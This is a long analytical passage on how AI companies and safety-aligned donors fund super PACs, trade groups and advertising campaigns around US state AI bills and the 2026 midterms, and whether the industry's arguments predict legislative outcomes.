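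Super PACs must also report whom they pay, but the best-known AI network has been evasive about this. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most state AI laws, gave $10 million each to two affiliates: American Mission, which backs Republicans, and Think Big, which backs Democrats. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleged that about 94 percent of American Mission's spending and about 97 percent of Think Big's had gone to two Delaware companies. Both companies were formed on 30 October 2025, use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and have no website. Campaign Legal Center believes they exist to hide which consultants and advertisers do the work.

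By late October the network had routed more than $30 million this way, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's reporting. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. Nobody is likely to settle the question soon, because for more than a year the FEC has lacked the four commissioners it needs to act on complaints, as NOTUS reported in May.

### Groups that speak for small firms

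The American Innovators Network is fairly open about its backers, though not in the footers of its web pages. Its launch announcement named a16z, Y Combinator and three younger companies (Anyscale, Exowatt and Sourcegraph) as partners, but did not give the amounts. Axios reported that the network's director, Vanessa Day, had been a vice president at the consulting firm Targeted Victory. The firm's head, Zac Moffatt, later became one of the two leaders of the super PAC Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The network and the super PAC therefore have a major backer, a16z, and a consulting firm in common.

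Even so, "Little Tech" advocates don't simply speak for the largest companies. Luther Lowe, who runs public policy at Y Combinator, spent years at Yelp pressing for antitrust action against Google. Venture investors profit when their start-ups succeed, so a16z has reason to care about what a rule costs a young company. But it has also invested in OpenAI, so it gains when a very large laboratory escapes a rule.

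The members of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, which runs Internet for Growth, buy and sell online advertising. A restaurant such as Katy Noochlaor's is a potential customer of those members, not one of the firms that fund the association. Chamber of Progress and TechNet are more conventional trade groups. Google, Apple and Amazon help fund Chamber of Progress, and TechNet's members include many of Silicon Valley's biggest companies. Neither group hides this, although both warn about harm to start-ups when that helps their case.

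The American Edge Project is the best-documented case of a large company paying for small-business arguments. Meta gave it $38 million in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Newsio reported that the project's website listed Facebook as one member of a coalition that included the National Small Business Association and the National Black Chamber of Commerce. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, thought Facebook might be the only funder.

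Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation* (2022) describes how American Edge used small businesses and fear of China to persuade lawmakers to oppose antitrust enforcement, which at the time threatened Facebook more than small firms. American Edge also gave money to its coalition partners. According to *Working the Refs*, from Campaign for Accountability's Tech Transparency Project, one group received $25,000 and published a 21-page paper arguing that American security depends on a strong technology sector. The paper disclosed the grant on its last page. Another group received $7,500 and was among several recipients that published supportive opinion articles. American Edge has since moved on to AI, with advertisements urging people to write to Congress against "anti-innovation legislation" and a template letter about China's lead in AI patents.

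The Connected Commerce Council was also in that coalition. Google and Amazon funded the group, which presented itself as a voice for small firms that sell online. Most of the supposed members whom reporters contacted in 2022 said they did not belong to it. "Astroturf" describes the council much better than it describes the American Innovators Network, whose named partners know they are partners.

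### The advertising against AB 1064

The fight over California's AB 1064 gives a rare view of the sums involved in a state campaign. The 2025 bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. A rival bill, SB 243, mainly required companies to tell users that they were talking to software and to have a plan for users who mention suicide.

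*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reviews the state's lobbying disclosures for the first half of the year.

| Group | Position on AB 1064 | Lobbying on all California bills, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | Against | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | Against | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | Against | $40,000 |
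| Common Sense Media | For | Over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | For | $1,500 |

These opponents outspent these supporters by about five to one. Both totals include every group's spending on bills other than AB 1064, and the figures stop before the busiest weeks of the session.

The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups, also spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital advertisements about California politics. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, mostly by claiming it would "hurt classrooms" and take tools away from teachers. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on a similar message. Some of the network's other advertisements asked lawmakers to "stand with Little Tech".

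The classroom argument had some basis. Few developers could promise that a general chatbot was incapable of a harmful conversation, and Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, argued that the bill's definition of a companion covered nearly every AI tool. The network made the small-business argument in its letter to Governor Newsom, saying SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits that smaller companies could not easily absorb. Newsom signed SB 243 anyway and vetoed AB 1064.

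### Build American AI's supporters

Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4) affiliate, Build American AI, which claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" advocates in early 2026. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* traced most of them to Google and Meta advertisements that cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or a little over a dollar a name. The advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help the industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home.

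The people on the list are mostly real, and many campaigns build mailing lists this way, but it is much less clear what they agreed to. One advertisement said "Congress must act now", which a reader could take as a call for regulation, while the group's template letter asked legislators to clear away "unnecessary regulations". Someone who clicked on the advertisement might be surprised by the letter. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival network, dismissed the list as "vaporware", but a legislator's office can't easily tell a committed supporter from someone who once filled in a form.

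Build American AI then turned to influencers. WIRED reported that a marketing agency working for the group offered deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video, according to excerpts in The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from an opponent of the industry. Build American AI supplied sample lines about China taking Americans' data and jobs, including one that ended "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Two influencers who write about family life posted videos on the importance of building AI in America. They marked the posts as advertisements but did not name the advertiser.

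This is closer to astroturfing than the mailing list is. Viewers could see that someone had paid, but not that it was a political group, and the casual script made a lobbying message look like a parent's own worry. The message was the competitiveness argument in its simplest form and did not mention small firms.

### The money on the safety side

The groups that sponsored SB 1047 also had wealthy backers. The Center for AI Safety, the charity behind the bill's lead sponsor, has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Another Facebook co-founder, Chris Hughes, helped to start the Economic Security Project, the parent of a second sponsor. The law did not require any of the three sponsors to publish its donors, so it was about as hard for Californians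 to find out who was paying for their campaign as for the opponents' campaign.

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) with three affiliated super PACs, leads the safety side in elections. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In July, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. Anthropic had not mentioned that restriction in February. It became public only after a reporter asked whether the first gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. Until then, many news outlets had assumed that Anthropic was funding super PACs, and neither Anthropic nor Public First Action corrected them.

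The restriction also does less than it seems to. A 501(c)(4) may not make election work its main activity, and lawyers usually take that to mean less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Without Anthropic's money, those donors would have had to pay for the education too.

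Most of the other donors are anonymous. At the end of June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Only $20 million of that had come from Anthropic. Carson has said that the donors include employees of OpenAI and Google. Dario Amodei's own $1 million is public because he gave to the super PAC network (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Public First describes its cause as a fight against "Big Tech", an odd description given that its largest known donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion.

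A smaller super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. Its donors include current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at a16z, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Their own bosses or former partners fund Leading the Future.

Much of the published criticism of industry front groups comes from organizations that share a funder. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, gives money to the Tech Oversight Project, the Tech Transparency Project and Tech Policy Press, which published Lima-Strong's investigation. All three disclose this funding.

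### What a funder's name can tell

A funder can pay people to make an argument they don't believe, but it is usually easier to find people who already believe it and pay to get them an audience. Noochlaor may well have worried about her invoicing software before the advertising association contacted her. The $25,000 security paper may express views its writers had held for years. The payments don't show whether a speaker already believed the argument, because the records would look the same either way.

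Cases where allies' interests diverge are better evidence of sincerity. Chamber of Progress and CCIA, which speak for the largest companies, came round to SB 243 after its sponsor softened it. The American Innovators Network still asked Newsom to veto the bill, and gave a reason that applies mainly to small companies. This suggests it isn't just saying what Google would like.

Funding doesn't determine whether an argument is true, and how much it should count depends on whether anyone can check the claim. Anyone can read the bills and see that a16z was wrong that anyone who modified a large model would fall under SB 1047, and that EFF was right that a two-person start-up would fall under AB 412. When a company warns that it will leave the state, outsiders have only its word about its intentions, so its interest in being believed is a good reason for doubt. The same goes for a laboratory's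 warnings about dangers that only its own staff have seen.

Funding information is most useful for counting how many separate funders are behind the letters a legislator receives. Twenty letters for or against a bill may come from groups that share three or four funders.

### $21.3 million for one seat

The super PAC network Leading the Future began in August 2025 with a promise of more than $100 million. It wants a single national AI law that overrides state laws. The founders of a16z, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Campaign Legal Center lists another $50 million from a16z itself, but this probably counts the founders' money twice, because the network's three super PACs had reported only $75.8 million combined by July, according to Citation Needed, a site that tracks technology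 money in politics. In April the network claimed more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Pledges and undisclosed gifts to Build American AI could account for the difference.

Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went toward supporting or opposing Alex Bores, most of it in support. Bores, a New York assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, also counted other safety groups and put the spending at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

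Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote. The result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and told both AI companies on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had also been the favourite, with $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, argued that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin is an ally of Bores, who also thinks the spending drew attention to AI.

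Kovacevich suggested to Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future wanted to show that legislators who regulate AI without the industry's input will face a well-funded opponent, and Public First that they will have well-funded allies. Leading the Future's signal has not deterred everyone. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI transparency bill, won a state Senate contest that same day after campaigning against AI super PACs.

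The groups' advertisements largely left out AI and concentrated on immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to Particle News, so voters might not have guessed what the donors cared about. In Illinois, Leading the Future's affiliate praised Democrats for supporting the Affordable Care Act (Political Bytes, 2026). Public First's Democratic affiliate defended Bores over his past work for the data company Palantir, whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale had given $250,000 to American Mission through a company. None of these messages used the small-business argument. In Florida's race for governor, both networks supported Byron Donalds, and Public First's advertisements praised his apparent opposition to federal preemption, a policy Leading the Future wants.

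By the end of June, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Public First's candidates had won ten of eleven races. These records mean little, because most of the candidates were incumbents, who nearly always win.

### The retreat and the results

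Both networks became much more cautious after the primaries. Shortly before the vote, they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to Sledge's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (The Intercept, 2026). Sledge calculated that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers he interviewed thought the companies had underestimated public anger about data centres and jobs. He also pointed out that money spent on certain winners isn't necessarily wasted, because a few allies in safe seats can be enough to block a bill in Congress.

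Leading the Future had a harder autumn than its rival, Public First Action. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted his gift, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. The network also gave $200,000 of support to a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which is odd for a group that wants light regulation. Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*, reported that Public First Action put another $3 million behind the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

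Many accounts of the results combine AI money with cryptocurrency money, which makes the AI industry's losses look much larger than they were. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that crypto accounted for $170 million of the $250 million the two industries spent on the midterms. White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, put $74.7 million on the losing side of the competitive races called by the morning after the vote, but $64 million of that was crypto groups' failed effort to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate.

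*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) used White's tracker to report that the AI groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That is about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion in outside spending on congressional races that Semblen counted in *The 2026 midterms, analyzed*. The $79 million excludes state elections, where Meta has committed at least $45 million of its own money. The table lists some of the AI groups' spending in competitive seats.

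| Race | AI money | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's affiliates | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
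| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |

Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline", so AI did become an issue there, though not in the way the donors intended. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. One of the few advertisements that discussed AI regulation ran in Kansas, where Alliance for a Better Future, whose candidate also lost, warned that politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate AI "for their benefit".

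A bad year for Republicans explains the November election results at least as well as voters' opposition to AI donors does. Republicans lost across the country, including many whom no AI group had helped, and an earlier survey had ranked AI only 29th among 39 issues that matter to voters. A poll for Guardrails Alliance found that about three-quarters of likely voters in three states would be less likely to support a candidate backed by an AI super PAC. But Guardrails Alliance had an interest in that result, and people often tell pollsters that they dislike outside money of any kind.

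Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank.

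## Do the arguments predict what legislatures do?

Companies pay to spread the three arguments because they expect legislators and governors to act on them. It is hard to tell whether the arguments have this effect, because most bills fail regardless of what people say about them.

### Most bills die anyway

By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 bills to regulate AI in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, about 12 percent. CCIA used a list last updated on 10 July, so its count excludes laws that governors signed later that year, including SB 53 and New York's rent law.

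Other trackers count bills differently. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for clients, covers the whole year. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, used a Vanderbilt University database and a much shorter list of bills that set general rules for private organisations. They wrote for the Consumer Federation of America, which was arguing against federal preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI, and the bills it counted as successes include some that had passed but still needed a signature.

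| Source | What it counted in 2025 | Bills | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIA | AI bills, to July | 1,134 | 131 | 12% |
| MultiState | AI bills, full year | 1,208 | 144 | 12% |
| Winters and Weiland | AI bills in the Vanderbilt database, to August | 1,065 | 219 | 21% |
| Winters and Weiland | General rules for private organisations, to July | 56 | 6 | 11% |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private companies | 210 | 20 | 10% |

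These rates are ordinary, since on average less than 15 percent of all state bills become law, according to MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws*. Only 28 of the 144 AI laws that MultiState counted put specific duties on private developers or deployers, while 67 dealt with deepfakes.

Enactment rates vary widely between states. In CCIA's figures, North Dakota and Utah had enacted 20 of their 26 bills by July, New York 5 of 131 and Massachusetts none of 54. A lobbyist who opposed every AI bill would have looked very effective in Massachusetts and ineffective in North Dakota.

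A bill's failure is weak evidence that the small-business argument works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 percent of bills pass when nobody makes the argument, and that the argument kills half of the bills that would otherwise pass. Then 94 percent of the bills that face it fail, compared with 88 percent of the rest. Failure is therefore only 1.07 times as likely if the argument works as it is if the argument has no effect. A bill that passes despite the argument is stronger evidence against its effectiveness, because passage is half as likely if the argument works.

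To distinguish a 6 percent pass rate from a 12 percent one with the usual statistical confidence, a researcher would need roughly 350 bills that faced the argument and 350 similar bills that did not. The Future of Privacy Forum found only 210 relevant bills in a year, and opponents probably made the argument against most of those that advanced.

### Nineteen bills and ordinances

The table covers state and local measures that would have restricted private companies and whose opponents left a record of their main arguments. A dash means no governor was involved or nothing has changed since.

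| Measure | Main arguments against it | Did it reach small firms? | Legislative vote | Governor | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland facial recognition ban, 2020 | Shops' safety | Yes | Passed | – | – |
| Baltimore facial recognition ban, 2021 | Small-business; useful products lost | Yes | 13–2 | – | Lapsed at end of 2022 |
| Erie County biometrics ban, 2026 | Theft | Yes | 7–3 | – | – |
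| New York City biometrics ban, 2026 | Small-business; theft | Yes | No vote yet | – | – |
| Colorado rent software, 2025 | Competitiveness; existing law is enough | Yes, in part | Passed | Vetoed | – |
| New York rent software, 2025 | Small-business and "banning math", in court | Yes | Passed | Signed | Judge blocked part |
| Colorado personalised prices, 2026 | Lost discounts | If they personalise prices | Passed | Vetoed | – |
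| New York personalised prices, 2026 | Lost discounts | If they personalise prices | Passed | Undecided | – |
| New York City personalised prices, 2026 | Lost discounts | If they personalise prices | 44–5 | – | – |
| California SB 1047, 2024 | All three | No | 49–15, 30–9 | Vetoed | SB 53 followed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Small-business; revenue test misses risky firms | Light duties only | Passed | Signed | – |
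| California SB 243, 2025 | Small-business | Yes | Passed | Signed | – |
| California AB 1064, 2025 | Harm to classrooms | Yes | Passed | Vetoed | – |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Small-business; competitiveness | Almost none | Passed | Signed after a deal | Rewritten in 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Patchwork | Light duties only | 110–0, 52–5 | Signed | – |
| Colorado SB 24-205, 2024 | Small-business; competitiveness | Yes, with exemptions | 41–22, 28–7 | Signed | Delayed, then replaced |
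| Virginia HB 2094, 2025 | Small-business | Yes | Passed | Vetoed | – |
| Connecticut AI bill, 2024 | Patchwork; too early to regulate | Yes, with exemptions | No final vote | Threatened a veto | SB 5 followed |
| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | Patchwork | Some duties | Passed | Signed | – |

Legislatures and councils passed 17 of the 19 bills. That rate is far higher than one in eight, but only because a bill attracts letters, advertisements and reporters when it looks likely to pass. The 19 leave out bills that died quietly in committee, where opponents have the best chance of stopping them.

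Governors signed seven of the bills and vetoed five. Four of the eleven measures that legislators and governors approved later lapsed or lost some of their force, as the last column shows. So opponents of these measures lost almost every floor vote but did much better before and after those votes.

The small-business argument doesn't predict the vetoes. Before the governor decided, opponents relied on it against four of the seven bills that governors signed and two of the five they vetoed. Whether a bill actually reached small firms is a slightly better predictor. Governors vetoed four of the eight that did and one of the four that mostly did not. But if Hochul had vetoed the RAISE Act, which is in the second group, both rates would be one half.

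A more promising pattern is that governors tend to veto bans. Five of the twelve bills would have forbidden a product or practice, at least under some conditions, and governors vetoed four of them. They vetoed only one of the other seven, which include the RAISE Act because the text Hochul agreed to dropped its ban on unsafe releases. If the five vetoes had been spread at random across the twelve bills, at least four would have fallen on bans about 5 percent of the time.

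This pattern is fragile, though, since a search through a dozen bills will usually turn one up. New Jersey, Maryland and Connecticut enacted pricing bans in 2026, but the table omits them because their opponents' arguments are harder to trace. With those three included, four of eight bans were vetoed, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time. New York's pricing bill is also a ban, so Hochul's decision on it will be a small test of the pattern.

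A deeper problem is that opponents made some version of the arguments against nearly every bill in the table, which leaves almost no bills that did not face them for comparison.

### The governor's own views

Perhaps the governors would have made the same decisions without hearing from industry. Polis is the best example. By early June 2026 he had vetoed 12 bills that year, beating the personal record he set in 2025, according to Paul and Dolven (2026), in *Term-limited Colorado governor sets personal veto record*. They included a bill to stop card companies charging swipe fees on sales tax and another to help firefighters with cancer. He could not run again, so vetoes carried less political risk for him than for a governor facing voters. Since he rejected so many bills on other subjects, he may have doubted the two pricing bills even without a trade association's lobbying.

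Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was predictable on similar grounds. Before Newsom decided, Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress forecast a veto, telling Pluribus News that the governor was focused on the state's economy and saw technology as its "crown jewel". Kovacevich was lobbying for a veto, but he based his forecast on Newsom's outlook rather than on the bill.

This explanation overlaps with the competitiveness argument, which is itself a worry that a rule will drive away an industry. A lobbyist's letter may give a governor a respectable reason for what he already wanted to do. The explanation also can't account for the same governor treating similar bills differently. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and AB 1064 but signed SB 53 and SB 243, and Lamont threatened to veto Connecticut's 2024 bill but signed SB 5 two years later. The governors' general outlook probably changed less than the bills did.

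Party only weakly predicts which states adopt AI laws. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, modelled adoption between 2018 and 2022, when state legislators introduced 181 AI bills and enacted 27. They found no significant link between the governor's party and adoption, and weak evidence that states where Democrats controlled the whole government adopted more. Democratic legislators were more likely to vote for bills that protected consumers.

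### Anger over prices and data centres

The other rival explanation is that legislators respond to angry voters, and that industry's arguments work only when voters aren't paying attention. Rent is a good test of this. Legislators in 23 states introduced bills on rent-setting algorithms in 2025 (Clark 2025, *State Lawmakers' Concern with AI-Based Home Rental Pricing*). Anger over rents probably helps explain the number of bills, but most of them failed, as most bills do.

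Data centres give stronger support. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that for fifteen years state laws on them did little except grant tax breaks. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 28 data-centre laws, many of which gave states more control. Oklahoma told electricity companies to make very large customers cover the costs they cause, and Washington State ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment. Legislators in Maine and New York passed moratoriums, but Maine's governor vetoed the one there.

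The competitiveness argument should be strongest for data centres, since a company can easily build its next one in a neighbouring state. Legislators in both parties still added restrictions, presumably because their constituents were worried about electricity bills. The frontier laws are much harder to explain by pressure from constituents, since Illinois passed its audit requirement almost unanimously even though AI ranked low among voters' concerns.

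Parinandi and colleagues found that states were less likely to adopt AI laws when unemployment or inflation was high. They suggest that lawmakers feared looking more interested in AI than in jobs. But unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, which may also explain why fewer laws passed. The study used one national inflation figure per year, so it had only a handful of inflation values.

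National politics also makes it harder to tell whether the arguments predict what legislatures do. *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, found that legislators introduced dozens of broad bills against algorithmic discrimination in 2025 and that all of them failed. Opponents had used the small-business argument against such bills, including Virginia's, but the report attributes the shift away from them partly to a separate cause, the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes.

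### What research on lobbying has found

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues avoided relying on famous cases by drawing lobbying organisations at random from federal disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each which federal issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed every issue for about four years.

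Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on six in ten after four. When policy did change, the change was more often large than modest.

Money predicted very little. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 percent of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 percent. One reason is that a rich group's campaign provokes its rivals to organise. Another is that rich and poor groups often join the same side, as telephone companies and Mexican-American organisations did against a tax on phone bills, so they win or lose together. The balance of resources was very lopsided on only 19 of the 98 issues. Among those 19, the richer side won six of the seven issues where it defended existing policy, but only five of the twelve where it wanted a change.

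Government support mattered more. The researchers estimated that defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the president's administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. This matches the encryption fight, where industry won once the administration gave way. The finding may also explain why governors are so important in the AI cases.

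Whoever defends the status quo has an advantage. On AI that has usually been industry, because most states started with no AI rules. When industry wanted a new law, as with the SAFE Act and the moratorium on state AI laws, its opponents had the advantage. The advantage also shifted in Colorado once the 2024 law had passed, and the law's opponents needed two years to replace it.

Baumgartner and colleagues coded the arguments of 172 competing sides. About 54 percent of sides talked about costs to businesses or other private parties. Defenders of existing policy stressed the costs of the other side's plan slightly more often than people seeking change did (47 percent against 40), but the difference was not significant. Because both sides use this argument about equally often, it can't be a good predictor of who wins.

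Defenders of existing policy were more than three times as likely as advocates of a new law to say that a proposal needed more study, and more than twice as likely to warn about precedent. Car makers fighting fuel-economy rules argued on competitiveness grounds that the rules would mean fewer American jobs and more foreign ones. These arguments only have to make legislators hesitate, whereas advocates have to show that a new law would work.

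Two of the 98 issues directly involved small firms, which won one and lost the other. Banks spent years trying to stop credit unions, which are nonprofit lenders, from expanding. The banks lost repeatedly despite their money, and one of their lobbyists complained that "no one wants to tax mom and pop". Credit unions also had a friendly federal regulator, so their image may not fully explain their success. Small oil refiners opposed a rule to cut sulphur in petrol. Their complaint was believable, since large refiners could bear the cost more easily and may have welcomed the rule, but they lost because the scientific evidence was strong and car makers had sided with environmentalists.

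The study also found that framing was much harder in Washington than in the disease experiment. The terms of debate changed on only 4 of the 98 issues during the study, and on 3 of those the new frame was added to the old ones without replacing them. Lobbyists keep using the same arguments because opponents fight every attempt to change the terms, and because a lobbyist who brings a new story every year loses credibility. That helps explain why arguments from the 1990s encryption debate reappeared almost unchanged in letters about SB 1047.

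The research has two important limits. It covered attempts to reframe old issues, but AI was a new one, and whoever describes a new issue first may have more influence. Four years is also a short time for a debate to change. Press coverage of death-row inmates cleared by DNA tests did change the debate on capital punishment, but over many years.

The evidence comes from the federal government of 2002, before super PACs existed, so it may not apply to state legislatures in 2026. The finding about money may also understate the power of a few organisations. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on each side cancels out, while the positions of the most established groups still affect what passes. If that holds for AI, knowing what Google or the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants would matter more than knowing how much everyone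 spent.

Newer work on AI has mostly studied states and parties. One study that *Regulating AI* (2026) cites found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. This is relevant because opponents of a bill often propose a committee instead, as Polis's administration did in 2024. But states that want to regulate AI may also be more likely to set up committees. The models in Parinandi and colleagues include no measure of lobbying or of the arguments used. Nobody appears to have published a study that codes the arguments made for and against several hundred state AI bills and compares the bills' outcomes.

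### Influence that a count misses

Even that study would miss a good deal if it recorded only whether each bill passed. It would count Texas's HB 149 as a victory for regulation, even though the bill was famous for its duties on private companies and the final version applied many of them only to public agencies, as MultiState describes.

The revenue floor in SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 exemption for small deployers both narrowed a law without defeating it. A researcher could measure an exemption by using federal firm-size statistics to estimate how many firms each published version of a bill covers, then checking whether the change followed a dated letter asking for it. This would work well for the frontier laws, which cover a few well-known companies, but less well for Colorado, because firm-size statistics don't show how many small employers and landlords use AI to make decisions. Sponsors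 also write some exemptions before anyone complains, perhaps because they think the exemptions are sensible or because they expect complaints.

Legislators removed SB 53's audit requirement and cut its maximum penalty by 90% before passing it. A researcher could list the duties, the largest penalty and who may sue in each version of a bill, then compare the amendments with lobbyists' written requests. ACLU (2026) recommends standard formats for legislative texts so that computers can analyse them, which would make this comparison practical for a thousand bills.

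In 2024, California Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal proposed fining social media companies up to $1 million for harming children. His bill won unanimous votes before a Senate spending committee lowered the fines and made the law harder to trigger. The changes closely followed Meta's recommendations, according to Pluribus News, and Lowenthal shelved the bill. In the same session, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan withdrew a bill against AI discrimination after the Senate had cut it back drastically. A count of failed bills would include both but omit the amendments that preceded their withdrawal. Comparing the amendments with lobbyists' proposals would show whose wording the committee adopted, but not whether an argument, a campaign donation or a good point about drafting had persuaded it.

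Baumgartner and colleagues noted that many issues never come up, and a Cato Institute review of their book gives the concerns of the poor as an example. The best evidence about bills that are never introduced would be the requests that members make to their legislature's drafting office and then abandon, but these are often confidential. Researchers could instead survey legislators and their aides about which bills they dropped and why. The answers would be imperfect, since few politicians like to admit that they dropped a bill out of fear of a super PAC.

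Comparing state lawmaking before and after a federal threat can be misleading. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted AI laws that year, a drop of ten from the 39 that had done so by the same date in 2025. Brennen thinks Trump's executive order and the campaign for preemption may have discouraged some states. But Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, which had all enacted AI laws by July 2025, have no regular session in even-numbered years, so the calendar probably explains four of the ten.

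The states with the most federal broadband money at risk did not clearly hold back from passing AI laws. In July, states without new AI laws had more at risk on average, $921 million against $742 million for states with them. Brennen calculated that a single new law in California would give the states with new laws the higher average, and Newsom signed one in September.

Pressure against AI regulation may also lead to new bills. Brennen and colleagues think the 2025 push for a moratorium helped start efforts in several Democratic states to pass strong AI laws, including the RAISE Act.
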